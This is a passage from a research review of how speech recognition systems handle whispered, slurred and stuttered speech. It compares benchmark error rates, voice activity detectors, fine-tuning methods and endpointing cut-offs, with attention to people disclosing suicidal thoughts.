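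The Qwen deployment was different because the researchers controlled the VAD that ran before the model. They lowered its threshold for speech, made it wait for two seconds of silence and kept more audio around each stretch of speech. The share of whispered words left out fell from 32.2% to 5.7%. The extra sensitivity did no measurable harm on the quiet and fan-noise messages that finished processing, where the relaxed setting did slightly better than the default.

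The team didn't repeat this on EARS, where Qwen's WER of 32.0% comes from the default setting and probably reflects the VAD more than the model. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading with a separate evaluation, in which Qwen3-ASR had a WER of 7.0% on the American whispers in wTIMIT, only two percentage points above its WER on the same speakers' normal speech.

In a further experiment, the researchers isolated the VAD's effect by running Whisper Large V3 in three ways. In the first, the app used a VAD to choose where to cut the recording but sent all the audio to the model. In the second and third, the app also discarded the audio that the VAD classed as silence. One used Silero, a widely available open VAD, and the other used TEN, a newer open alternative.

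| Audio sent to Whisper | Quiet messages, WER | Whispered messages, WER | EARS whispers, WER | EARS speakers at 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 8.3% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 20 of 107 |
| Only what Silero classed as speech | 8.0% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 62 of 107 |
| Only what TEN classed as speech | 7.2% | 10.7% | 14.4% | 24 of 107 |

All three setups used the same recognition model. On the team's whispered messages, discarding audio with Silero multiplied the word error rate (WER) by five, while using TEN left it almost unchanged. On EARS, WER rose from 11.5% to 14.4% with TEN, a difference small enough to be chance. Neither voice activity detector made recognition worse on the quiet messages, so a developer who tested only normal speech would have no reason to suspect a problem with Silero.

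A voice activity detector (VAD) divides audio into short windows, here 32 milliseconds long, and estimates the probability that each contains speech. At a threshold of 0.5, Silero classed 37% of the windows in the whispered messages as speech, while TEN classed 79%. The app kept a little audio on either side of the detected speech, but not enough to recover the long stretches of whisper that Silero had rejected.

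Lowering Silero's threshold helped only a little. At 0.2, Silero still classed only 52% of the windows as speech, and Whisper's WER was 41.1%. Silero was apparently giving many whispered windows a probability close to zero. Mansoor and colleagues don't examine why, but a detector that had learned to associate speech with vibrating vocal cords would behave this way.

Developers discard audio partly because Whisper sometimes writes text during silence, which a VAD can prevent. A more permissive VAD offers less protection. In recordings with several people talking in the background, TEN classed 97% of the windows as speech, compared with 80% for Silero. The researchers didn't test what Whisper would write from the extra background talk. Missed whispers and text wrongly added from silence or background talk both matter for someone who is whispering because other people are in the house.

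Removing a VAD from the app may not be enough, because the server may run another. In a second Whisper deployment, 2 of the 16 whispered messages never left the device while the app's Silero detector was on. Turning it off lowered WER on whispered speech from 80.7% to 61.1%. The server still ran its own speech detection, which the researchers could neither turn off nor measure, and this may account for some of the remaining loss.

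Audio can also disappear before an app receives it. Phones and earphones often suppress background noise, and they can treat a whisper as noise. In *NasoVoce*, Rekimoto, Nishimura and Yang (2026) tested Voice Isolation on Apple's AirPods Pro 2 inside a train. It reduced the train noise around normal speech but removed almost all of a whisper. This was a single demonstration by researchers presenting their own device for capturing whispers, and they reported no count of lost words.

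Rekimoto and colleagues propose glasses with a microphone and a vibration sensor in the nose pads. Combining the two signals improved recognition of whispers in moderate and heavy noise, but the benefit shrank as the noise grew because whispering makes the nose vibrate only weakly. Few people in a crisis are likely to be wearing such glasses, so for most of them the practical remedies are in the phone and the app.

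### Training systems on whispers

When the whisper reaches the model, training can reduce the remaining errors. Much of the evidence comes from Mandarin, which should be harder than English because it uses pitch to distinguish words and a whisper has no pitch. In *AISHELL6-whisper*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) recorded 167 people reading poetry in a studio, for about 30 hours in a normal voice and 30 in a whisper. They measured the character error rate, which is calculated like WER but counts written characters instead of words.

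Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.95% on the normal recordings and 18.93% on the whispers. Further training on the collection, known as fine-tuning, cut the whispered error rate to 6.69%. The researchers then trained the model to transcribe normal and whispered versions of the same sentence together, which lowered the rate to 4.53%. Adding video of the speaker's lips and a small component that adjusts the encoder's output for whispers lowered it to 4.13%.

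Some, but not all, newer general-purpose systems had already closed much of the gap. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, three systems had error rates between 0.64% and 0.72% on the normal Mandarin recordings. On the whispers, the rates were 1.58% for Seed-ASR, 3.79% for Qwen3-ASR and 19.50% for Fun-ASR. As with Zoom and Gemini in English, a low error rate on normal speech did not predict a low one on whispers.

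Xu and colleagues went further by training a model to estimate how reliable the sound is. They attached a small module to Qwen2-Audio and trained it to predict the speaker's pitch from the encoder's output. Large prediction errors mark a moment as unreliable. The confidence at time t is

confidence(t) = 1 − (prediction error at t / maximum error)

with the fraction limited to the range from 0 to 1. When the decoder weighs up which moments of the recording to use, the model adds a multiple of this confidence to each moment's score, so unreliable moments count for less. The module also produces a summary of the whole recording's quality, which the decoder receives before it starts to write.

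Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2-Audio gave an error rate of 3.98% on the Mandarin whispers. The moment-by-moment confidence alone reduced it to 3.45%, the summary alone to 1.84% and both together to 1.31%. The combined result is the lowest published rate on the collection, but only 0.27 points below Seed-ASR's. The model had trained on other recordings from the same studio, so its advantage might shrink on whispers recorded on phones.

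The gains in English were smaller. On American whispers in wTIMIT, Whisper had a WER of 8.2% and the new model 5.9%. On Singaporean whispers, the figures were 19.0% and 10.8%. Accent and whispering seem to compound each other, since whispering raised Whisper's WER by 3 percentage points for American speakers and 10 for Singaporean speakers.

A model that is more sensitive to faint speech may also be more likely to write text when it hears only noise. Xu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 clips of sounds such as wind and humming machines, some of which also contained very faint speech. On clips with no transcribable speech, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text about 25% of the time, and the fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio 35.5%, compared with 4.5% for the new model. The researchers credit the quality summary, but when they removed components of the model to test their effects, they measured accuracy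 on whispers, not how often the model wrote text for noise. Their training data also included 200 hours of pure noise, which may explain part of the improvement.

Real whispered recordings are still scarce. The wTIMIT dataset has about 26 hours of them, while the original Whisper model was trained on 680,000 hours of speech. Researchers therefore make artificial whispers by removing the sound of vocal cord vibration from normal recordings. Lin and colleagues added three hours of these to their training data and reduced whispered WER from 44.4% to 36.3%. Adding much more artificial whispering, mostly from American audiobooks, reduced errors further for American speakers but raised the WER for Singaporean speakers from 40.1% to 49.2%. *FlowW2N* (2026) describes a system that converts whispers into normal-sounding speech and is also trained only on artificial whispers.

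Some published results probably overstate how well systems recognize whispers. Farhadipour and colleagues fine-tuned the Whisper model and reached word error rates below 1% on American and Singaporean whispers. But they appear to have used wTIMIT's original division into training and test recordings. Li, Su and colleagues warn that this division puts many of the same sentences in both sets, read by different speakers. A model can score well on such a test by learning the sentences, which would not help it recognize a whispered disclosure that wasn't in its training data.

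Farhadipour and colleagues also found a language detection error that more accurate transcription might not fix. Before fine-tuning, they let an earlier version of Whisper identify the language, and it classed more than 90% of the Singaporean speakers' whispered English as Malay. They avoided the error by bypassing language detection. An app can do much the same by setting the ASR system's language in advance, provided that the user doesn't switch languages when upset.

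## How well is slurred speech recognised?

Current ASR systems transcribe mildly slurred speech almost as accurately as clear speech, but they get more than half the words wrong when the slurring is severe. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with lasting dysarthria. Two studies of drunk speakers found that some systems lost accuracy and others did not. Nobody appears to have published a test on people slurring because of sedatives or exhaustion.

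### What slurring changes

People in a crisis slur for different reasons. Alcohol and sedatives impair the brain's control of the speech muscles, and an overdose can impair it so much that the person can't speak. Exhaustion can make speech movements slower and less precise. A stroke can cause slurring within minutes. Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy (a movement disorder that begins around birth) and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, which progressively weakens the muscles) can all cause lasting dysarthria. People with these conditions can also have suicidal thoughts, so research on dysarthria applies directly to some of the people who disclose them.

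The most obvious change in slurred speech is imprecise consonants. To make a "t", the tongue has to block the airflow and then release it. If the tongue doesn't close the gap, the "t" turns into a faint hiss or disappears, and what remains may be another real word. *EasyCall corpus* (2021), a study of spoken commands, gives the example of a speaker who has trouble with "st" and says something like "top" for "stop". The ASR system then transcribes "top", which matches the sound but is not the word the speaker meant. In the same way, an invented disclosure such as "I can't do this" could become "I can do this".

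Vowels can also become harder to tell apart. When the tongue moves less, the formants of different vowels lie closer together, so "bit" and "bet" sound more alike. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) notes that dysarthria can also make speech nasal and its speed uneven. Stretched sounds and gaps inside words make it harder to tell where one word ends and the next begins, and a long gap can cause the system to end the speaker's turn too early.

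### Tests on people with dysarthria

The largest collection of dysarthric speech comes from the Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on about 415 hours of it. The 524 speakers had Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a past stroke. Without further training, Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 17.8% on the 50 speakers in the final test. The newer large-v3 did worse, at 22.8%. Twenty-two teams submitted systems, and the winning one had a WER of 8.1% on speakers and sentences not in its training data.

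The scoring was lenient because the organisers compared each transcript with both a verbatim and a clean reference, kept the better result and capped the word error rate of any single recording at 100%. People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three-quarters of the speech, so the results are less informative about the other conditions.

Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested 25 recent systems on 11,218 of the project's recordings, with similar scoring. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a WER of 13.4%, compared with 1.1% on the normal speech in EARS. The EARS speech was a single well-known passage, however. Error rates rose sharply with the severity of the dysarthria.

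Alsayegh and Masood measured this rise in September 2025 by running eight commercial systems on TORGO, a speech collection that includes eight people with dysarthria from cerebral palsy or ALS. They used 732 recordings of 3 to 14 words each, about the length of a short disclosure, made with a head-mounted microphone. The last two columns of the table combine the results of all eight systems.

| Severity | Speakers | WER, best to worst system | Recordings with no errors | Recordings with a WER of 100% or more |
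|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9–7.6% | 87.2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7–31.6% | 42.7% | 5.4% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8–68.8% | 9.9% | 27.8% |

Substitutions made up 58 to 74% of the errors on severely slurred speech, depending on the system, whereas whispers mostly caused deletions. The resulting text can still read fluently. When one speaker said "The misguided souls have lost their way", OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote "The soldiers have lost."

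GPT-4o produced text in another language for 38 of the 284 recordings of severely slurred speech. Instructing it to transcribe the English speech verbatim largely prevented this and lowered its word error rate on severely slurred speech from 60.1% to between 52.9% and 54.5%. The same instructions didn't help Google's Gemini models on severely slurred speech and sometimes increased their errors on milder speech.

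Telling a model about the speaker's condition seems to help little. Moure and colleagues gave ten models the speaker's diagnosis, in some cases with clinicians' ratings of the voice. This made almost no difference or increased errors, except in one model that often described the audio instead of transcribing it unless it had detailed instructions. In two models examined more closely, unrelated text of the same length increased errors almost as much as accurate clinical details did. An app that detects possible slurring therefore probably can't correct the transcript just by telling the model about the slurring.

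People also struggle to understand slurred speech from strangers. In *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation*, eight untrained listeners transcribed recordings of three patients. Whisper large-v3 made fewer errors than most of the listeners on mild dysarthria, and its error rate was within their range on moderate and severe dysarthria. The study had only three patients, so it is weak evidence that Whisper matches human listeners in general, but it suggests that some slurred words are hard for anyone to make out.

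Results on UASpeech, another widely used collection, are less relevant to disclosures. Its 16 speakers with dysarthria recorded isolated words, so a decoder has no surrounding sentence to use as context. *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) describes the usual test, in which the training data include other recordings of the same speakers. All 255 test words also appear in the training data, 155 of them spoken by the same people and the other 100 by speakers without dysarthria. A low error rate on UASpeech therefore doesn't show that a system can recognise sentences from someone it wasn't trained on.

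### Speakers hidden by the average

*Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reports a word error rate (WER) of 26.0% for Whisper large-v3 on TORGO as a whole. When Alsayegh and Masood tested the same model on their selection of TORGO recordings, the WERs for the eight speakers with dysarthria were 1.6, 1.6, 13.5, 22.8, 41.0, 49.0, 53.8 and 69.9%. Only one of the eight was within ten points of 26%. A developer who saw only the average would expect a flawed but usable product, and would be wrong for at least half of these speakers.

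Severity groups are also rough categories. AssemblyAI, the most accurate system on severe speech, had a WER of 36% for one speaker in the severe group and 65% for another. Researchers don't always set the same boundaries between groups, either. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) puts one of the two speakers whom Alsayegh and Masood call moderate into a separate moderate-to-severe group.

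A system can greatly improve its average while still recognising some speakers poorly. Among people with Parkinson's disease in the 2025 challenge, the winning system reduced the average WER per speaker from 18.5% to 9.6%. The standard deviation, which measures how widely speakers differ, fell only from 19.3 to 14.0 points. Since WER can't go below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average means that some speakers have a WER far above the average.

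The number of recordings from each person matters as well. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes an entry to the second Speech Accessibility Project challenge, which is part of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026). The paper also reports how well an unmodified public model, Parakeet, transcribed 124 speakers. On sentences that did not appear in the training data, Parakeet's character error rate was 9.9% overall. The rate was 2.4% for the 37 speakers whom Whisper had transcribed best and 51.9% for the 26 whom Whisper had transcribed worst.

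If every speaker had counted equally, the overall rate would have been about 16%. It was lower because the people who were hardest to transcribe contributed less text. A product's usage statistics could be skewed in the same way, since people whom an assistant rarely understands are likely to stop using it.

### Drunk, sedated and exhausted speakers

*Towards Intoxicated Speech Recognition* (Zhang, Weninger and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed test of ASR on drunk speech. It uses the Alcohol Language Corpus of German recordings. Volunteers drank under supervision until they reached a blood alcohol level of their choice, gave a blood sample and then completed a speech test of up to 15 minutes. At least two weeks later, they returned to be recorded sober. The researchers trained a recogniser on sober speech from 104 people and tested it on 50 others, whose blood alcohol when drunk was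 at most 1.75 parts per thousand.

Word accuracy, which is normally 100% minus the WER, was 51.5% on sober speech, 49.8% on speech from people at or below 0.5 parts per thousand (a common legal limit for driving) and 47.9% on speech from people above it. Accuracy fell most on tongue twisters, from 89.7% to 76.4%. It fell by 6.5 points on commands such as street addresses and by 4.0 points on spontaneous speech, which is the closest of the three to a disclosure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell less on commands than on tongue twisters because drunk people often say commands slowly and with exaggerated care.

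The recogniser used methods that neural networks have since replaced, and it got about half the words wrong even when speakers were sober, so we can infer little about current products from its error rates. The effect of alcohol may also be overstated. Every speaker was recorded drunk first and sober second, with much of the same material, so practice could explain some of the improvement in the sober recordings.

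*Machine learning-based detection of alcohol intoxication through speech analysis* (2025) used 636 recordings of tongue twisters spoken by sober and drunk people. Two systems, VOSK and Caesar-R, generally became less accurate when people were drunk, but Whisper and Google's system became more accurate. If the drunk speakers slowed down, the tongue twisters may have been easier to follow. Well-known tongue twisters may also have been in the training data for Whisper and Google's system, which would let them fill in a slurred word. Neither would necessarily help them recognise a disclosure from someone in distress.

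There is evidence that exhaustion changes the voice, but not that it causes more ASR errors. According to *Survey on biomarkers in human vocalizations* (2024), software can estimate how sleepy someone is from a single sustained vowel, but the changes it detects might be too slight to alter the transcript. The effect of sedatives is difficult to estimate even indirectly, because it would depend heavily on the drug and the dose.

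### Does dysarthria predict what happens with alcohol?

Drunk speech shares several features with dysarthria. The review *Voice Stress Analysis* describes drunk speech as slow and poorly articulated, with omissions and errors. One study it covers analysed the speech of the captain of the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that caused a major oil spill in 1989. He spoke fewer syllables per second and made more errors an hour before and an hour after the accident than 33 hours before it. Witnesses had described him as intoxicated.

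The project *Speech of Intoxicated Speakers*, at Munich's Institute of Phonetics and Speech Processing, analysed the Alcohol Language Corpus and found that in intoxicated speech "s" and "sh" partly converged, the vocal folds vibrated less regularly, and pauses became longer and more frequent. All three changes could also occur in dysarthria and cause similar recognition errors.

The Munich researchers found that drunk speakers mostly kept their vowels distinct, and some women made them more distinct than when sober. Alcohol also raised the pitch of the voice. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues describe the typical dysarthria of Parkinson's disease as quiet and flat in pitch, with breathy or even whispered speech. Speech under heavy sedation might resemble Parkinson's speech more closely than drunk speech does, because sedation weakens breathing and movement, but this is a guess.

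People also vary more in how alcohol affects them than a single severity scale would suggest. About 60 to 80% of the speakers in the Munich project showed clear signs of intoxication, while some hid it almost perfectly, even after drinking a lot. A small group sounded more sober after drinking than before. The speakers knew they were being recorded and may have tried to compensate, which someone alone and in distress might not do.

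Moderate drunkenness probably causes error rates closer to those for mild dysarthria than to the rates above 50% for severe dysarthria. Someone who can barely speak after an overdose may fall into the severe range. A stroke could cause anything from slight slurring to unintelligible speech, and may also cause aphasia, which affects the ability to use or understand language. Slurring is a warning sign in both emergencies, but a transcript doesn't show it.

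### Fine-tuning on slurred speech

Fine-tuning can train an ASR model to match an unusual sound to a familiar word. Pooled fine-tuning uses recordings from many people and is meant to improve recognition of speakers who are not in the training data. Personalised fine-tuning uses recordings from one person.

Both often rely on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction. If W is one of the model's tables of numbers, LoRA replaces it with

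W + B × A

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. For a W with 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, B might have 8 columns and A 8 rows. Training then adjusts 20,480 numbers instead of about 1.6 million. This reduces the memory needed and makes the model less likely to memorise a small set of recordings.

Fine-tuning on recordings pooled from many speakers has reduced errors on dysarthric speech, by about half in one study. Moure and colleagues used LoRA on Voxtral-Small, a model that accepts both sound and text, and reduced its word error rate from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers outside the training data. Nguyen and colleagues retrained all of Parakeet on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 speakers. On new speakers saying new sentences, character errors fell by 20% for the group that was easiest to transcribe and by 41% for the hardest. The hardest group's character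 error rate was still 30.6%, which would leave many sentences unreadable.

They also found that testing a model on sentences from its training data overstates its accuracy. The retrained model had a character error rate of 2.6% when new speakers said these familiar sentences and 6.4% when they said other sentences. Part of the gap arose because many of the familiar sentences were short commands. The 6.4% rate is the better guide to how accurately the model would transcribe a disclosure.

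Personalised fine-tuning can help someone whose speech general systems recognise poorly. Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, adapted Whisper to Condado, who has cerebral palsy and dysarthria. They trained it with LoRA on a few hundred recordings of his speech, then tested it on 100 new ones. Word error rate fell from 30% to 12% for Whisper large-v3 and from 49% to 17% for the smaller medium model. All the processing ran on their own hardware, so the recordings stayed private.

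A personalised system with a very small vocabulary can outperform people who know the speaker. *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria* describes a woman who had had a stroke 15 years earlier. A recogniser trained on 1,120 of her recordings identified which of 13 words she was saying 73% of the time, while 12 rehabilitation professionals who knew her averaged 57%. Such a system could let her call for help, but it couldn't transcribe a disclosure in her own words.

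Personalisation works because a lasting condition tends to affect a person's speech in consistent ways. Condado's family and colleagues learned to understand him over years, and the model learned similar patterns from his recordings. Someone slurring for the first time has no such recordings, and their speech may change within an hour as a drug takes effect or wears off. A model adapted to another person could add errors. If it had learned that one speaker's "top" usually means "stop", it might write "stop" when a drunk person meant "top".

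Pooled training is more promising for these speakers because it covers many kinds of slurring, but nobody appears to have tested a model trained on dysarthric speech with people who were drunk or sedated. Zhang and colleagues added drunk speech to their recogniser's training data, and its accuracy rose from 47.9 to 50.0% on drunk speech and from 51.5 to 52.9% on sober speech. Some of that gain probably came from having 50% more recordings, since accuracy on sober speech improved too. Training on drunk speech alone made the recogniser worse on both.

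## What happens to stutters, false starts and long pauses?

Speech recognition systems often turn repeated syllables into other words, and they tend to leave out fillers. A long pause can lead a voice assistant to respond before the speaker has finished the sentence. Most of the evidence comes from people who stutter. Their speech contains more disfluencies than other people's, including some that other speakers rarely produce, so error rates are probably higher for them than for a normally fluent person who hesitates out of fear or shame.

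### How each disfluency causes errors

The repeated part of a stuttered word is often a word itself, so the decoder may write it each time the speaker says it. "Be- be- become" may come out as "be be become". In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, an Apple study, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) give the example of "vocabulary", which can come out as "vocab cab Cavaleri".

The decoder favours likely wording, so an error on a stuttered word can spread to the words around it. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, tested eleven open ASR models on interviews with people who stutter. NVIDIA's Canary model transcribed "just kind of bur- bureaucratic stuff" as "just kind of your bureaucratic self". It transcribed another speaker's "you're you're you're a bully" as "you're bullied", which changes the person addressed from the bully to the victim. Stretched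 sounds, as in "mmmmom", caused the fewest errors, probably because a long "m" still sounds like an "m".

In a block, the speaker tries to make a sound but produces only silence or a gasp. A block contains no words to get wrong, but it resembles the silence at the end of a turn. Lea and colleagues compared 41 people with moderate or severe stutters and found that the system tended to cut people off more often if they blocked more often. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 0 means two measures are unrelated and 1 means they put people in the same order. Blocks had a correlation of only 0.21 with word error rate (WER), which could be chance, while part-word repetitions had a correlation of 0.85 with WER.

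Speech recognizers usually omit fillers, but they can also merge them with the next word. In *WhisperD*, a study of people with dementia (Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons, 2025), Whisper transcribed "uh distinct" as "staked".

A false start gives the decoder two candidate words for one place in the sentence. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (Alderete, Hui and Mohan, 2025) examined 5,300 slips of the tongue in podcasts, transcribed with WhisperX, a tool that runs Whisper on long recordings. When speakers said a wrong word, WhisperX wrote the word they meant 43% of the time, the word they said 31% of the time and something else 26% of the time. It wrote something else about 13 percentage points more often when speakers corrected themselves. Alderete and colleagues suggest that the wrong word and its correction compete. Words that speakers broke off partway caused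 fewer errors, perhaps because they gave the decoder less evidence for the wrong word. The percentages are approximate because a program sorted the outcomes with about 85% accuracy.

### Tests on people who stutter

*J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025) cites an earlier finding that the word error rate (WER) is three to four times as high for stuttered speech as for other speech. The figure comes from Lea and colleagues, who asked 91 people who stutter to record voice assistant commands and asked most of them to record text messages too. Apple's recogniser had an average WER of 19.8%, about four times the 5% that other publications had reported for consumer assistants. The ratio is rough because the two numbers come from different recordings.

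Few speakers had a WER near the average. WER was 4.8% for people with a mild stutter, 13.6% for those with a moderate one and 49.2% for those with a severe one, who were disfluent on more than a fifth of their words. Half the participants had a WER of 7.1% or less. Among the 41 people whose disfluencies the researchers labelled in detail, 81% of the errors were insertions, whereas whispering mostly causes deletions and severe slurring mostly causes substitutions.

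Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, compared fluent and stuttered speech in three-second clips from the same podcasts, which feature people who stutter. Sridhar transcribed 2,621 clips, once verbatim and once in a clean version, and corrected the stuttering labels on about a quarter of them. The original annotators had often confused stuttering with ordinary hesitation.

Stuttering roughly doubled Whisper's WER against the clean transcripts, from 23.4% on fluent clips to 48.9% on stuttered ones for large-v2, and from 23.0% to 42.0% for the newer large-v3. Repeated sounds caused the most errors, while fillers and whole-word repetitions caused fewer. Some of the errors were invented text, which large-v3 produced much less often than large-v2. The WER on fluent clips is probably high because the clips are short.

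The 2026 results look better but don't provide a new ratio, because Toyin and colleagues had no comparison group of people who don't stutter. They measured a WER of 16.1% for Whisper large-v3 and 13.9% for Canary, which was the most accurate of their eleven models when scored against clean transcripts. They used all 3,430 samples from their interviews, including fluent ones, while Sridhar and Wu had selected clips with stutters. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the leading commercial systems of 2026.

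For a normally fluent person in distress, the figures for fluent clips may be the better guide. Sridhar and Wu counted a long pause or a drawn-out "ummmm" as fluent if the speaker was thinking and the voice sounded relaxed. For someone who already stutters, recognition could be less accurate during distress than these tests suggest. Lea and colleagues' participants recorded themselves alone in a quiet place, and some people in a related survey said they stutter mainly when anxious.

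### Answering half a sentence

Suppose someone says "I told my sister I was fine", pauses for two seconds and adds "but I'm not". If endpointing ends the turn during the pause, the language model receives only the reassuring first part.

Lea and colleagues measured how often Apple's endpointing model cuts speakers off this way. The model estimates the probability that the speaker has finished, and it ends the turn when the estimate passes a threshold. Apple had set the threshold to cut off about 3% of utterances from the general population. At that setting, the model cut off 23.8% of utterances from 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, and more than half of the utterances from seven of them.

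The researchers then used recordings from 50 other people who stutter to choose three higher thresholds, one for each level of severity. The table shows how all four settings performed on the original 41 people.

| Threshold set for | Utterances cut off | Median wait after speech ended | Wait exceeded in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
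| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

The first increase in the threshold removed about four-fifths of the cut-offs and added 1.2 seconds of waiting. The benefit would probably be smaller for a disclosure, because the median utterance in the study had only six words. If a disclosure were five times as long and each fifth had the same independent risk of a cut-off, the threshold for a moderate stutter would cut off about 12% of disclosures (1 − 0.975⁵). The test also used finished recordings, so it doesn't show how people would react to an assistant that stayed silent for two or three seconds.

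Being cut off can make speech less fluent. One survey participant wrote that it "creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse". Of the 59 participants who were familiar with voice assistants, 36 said being cut off kept them from using one more often. On devices that offer it, holding down a button while speaking avoids the problem. All 27 participants who reported having such a device found the button useful, and some said it made them feel less rushed. But someone in crisis would have to know about the button beforehand, and smart speakers that people use from across a room don't have one.

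Newer models that listen and speak at the same time, known as full-duplex models, don't need a separate endpointing step, but they still have to decide when to speak. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes a model that responded sooner but handled pauses worse when its training data included a set of fast-paced conversations. Two other models trained on similar conversations, Moshi and PersonaPlex, showed the same pattern. Without those conversations, the paper's model waited until the words gave stronger evidence that the speaker had finished.

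Two benchmarks test whether models wait for a speaker who pauses to finish. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations in which a speaker pauses for more than half a second and then continues. A model fails if it starts talking before the speaker resumes, and models differed in how they handled these pauses. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether a model that stayed silent then gives a reply that reflects everything the speaker said. It tested 14 models, including current ones from OpenAI, Google and xAI, on waiting and seven other conversational skills, and their performance was uneven. Both benchmarks use everyday talk such as casual chat, where pauses are probably shorter than those of someone struggling to say that they want to die.

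### Missing fillers in clinical recordings

Hwang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ASR in a Clinical Context*, tested two versions of Whisper on psychiatric interviews with 59 French speakers, most of whom were at risk of psychosis. The interviews averaged 49 minutes, and trained assistants transcribed them verbatim. After the researchers standardised spelling and punctuation, the word error rate averaged 25%.

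Whisper most often left out fillers and other short words. When Hwang and colleagues removed 11 of these words from both sets of transcripts, along with common grammatical words and single letters, the word error rate fell eight percentage points to 17%. They attribute the drop to fillers that Whisper had left out, but the other removals may account for part of it.

The 11 words included "oui" and "non", French for "yes" and "no". Many may have been murmurs from a listener. But when a psychiatrist asks whether a patient has thought about suicide, "oui" can be the patient's whole disclosure, so losing it is much more serious than losing an "um". The study didn't separate patients' speech from clinicians', so it can't show how often Whisper dropped such answers or whose fillers went missing.

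Akinrintoyo and colleagues found that Whisper sometimes transcribed nothing when people with dementia spoke quietly. They don't report how often this happened or how quiet the voices were. Depression can also make people speak softly, so Whisper could miss a disclosure in the same way. But the study's overall error rates are a poor guide to people in crisis, because dementia also impairs memory and language, and most of the recordings came from tasks such as describing a picture.

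### Should the transcript keep the hesitations?

Whether a missing filler counts as an error depends on what the transcript is for. Toyin and colleagues scored each model against both verbatim and clean transcripts, and the rankings differed. Canary came first against the clean transcripts and second against the verbatim ones. Another NVIDIA model came first against the verbatim transcripts, with a WER of 17.2%, but fifth against the clean ones. That model relies mainly on the sound at each moment and less on the words it has already output, so it is less likely to leave out repetitions.

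Mansoor and colleagues made a similar comparison in their test of commercial systems. Their reader sometimes repeated or corrected words, so they scored each transcript against both the script, which was the message the reader meant to send, and the words the reader said. The table gives the WER on messages read in a quiet room for the two systems that have an optional clean-up setting.

| System and setting | Against the message meant | Against the words said |
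|---|---|---|
| Gemini, verbatim | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini, clean | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| ElevenLabs, verbatim | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| ElevenLabs, clean | 5.1% | 4.5% |

The clean settings brought both systems' transcripts much closer to the message the reader meant. Neither clean setting was clearly better than verbatim Gemini at matching the words the reader actually said. Gemini's clean setting scored slightly worse than its verbatim one on this measure, but the difference could be due to chance, and it reversed when the researchers used stricter rules to build the record of spoken words. ElevenLabs' clean setting still matched the spoken words better than its verbatim one, apparently because the verbatim transcripts contained many words that the reader hadn't said.

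In a disclosure, the words that the speaker takes back may matter more than the intended message, which is usually what matters in an email. Clean-up could reduce the invented example given earlier, "I can't go on, no, I mean I'm fine", to "I'm fine". The speaker may really have misspoken, but people also retract admissions out of shame or fear of the reaction. A language model that receives both statements can ask about the first. Nobody appears to have tested whether Gemini's or ElevenLabs' clean-up would remove a retracted phrase as long as this one.

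Cleaning up a transcript also has benefits. Lea and colleagues adjusted Apple's decoder to favour likely phrases, then removed fillers and improbable repetitions from its output. Together, these changes lowered WER from 25.4% to 9.9% and the share of commands that the assistant misinterpreted from 10.4% to 5.4%. Current language models are much more capable than the software that interpreted those commands and can probably interpret "I I don't" without help, so clean text may matter less to them. It would still help when a repeated syllable has been transcribed as an unrelated word.

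Hwang and colleagues argue that the frequency, manner and timing of fillers can give insight into a patient's mental state, though they didn't test this. Even if they are right, a language model might mistake a lifelong stutter for distress, or miss distress in someone who speaks fluently. People who stutter disagree about whether they want verbatim transcripts. Some in the Apple survey were annoyed to find every filler in their text messages, while Sridhar and Wu value verbatim transcripts because they let people decide how their speech is represented. An app could satisfy both by displaying clean text and sending the verbatim version to the language model.

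### Getting a verbatim transcript

A setting meant to keep disfluencies may keep only some of them. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, tested five systems on stories told by 22 people speaking English as a second language. With its disfluency setting on, AssemblyAI's transcripts had about as many fillers as the speakers had said but only 9 of their 40 repetitions. Rev AI's kept 32 of the repetitions and nearly all the fillers.

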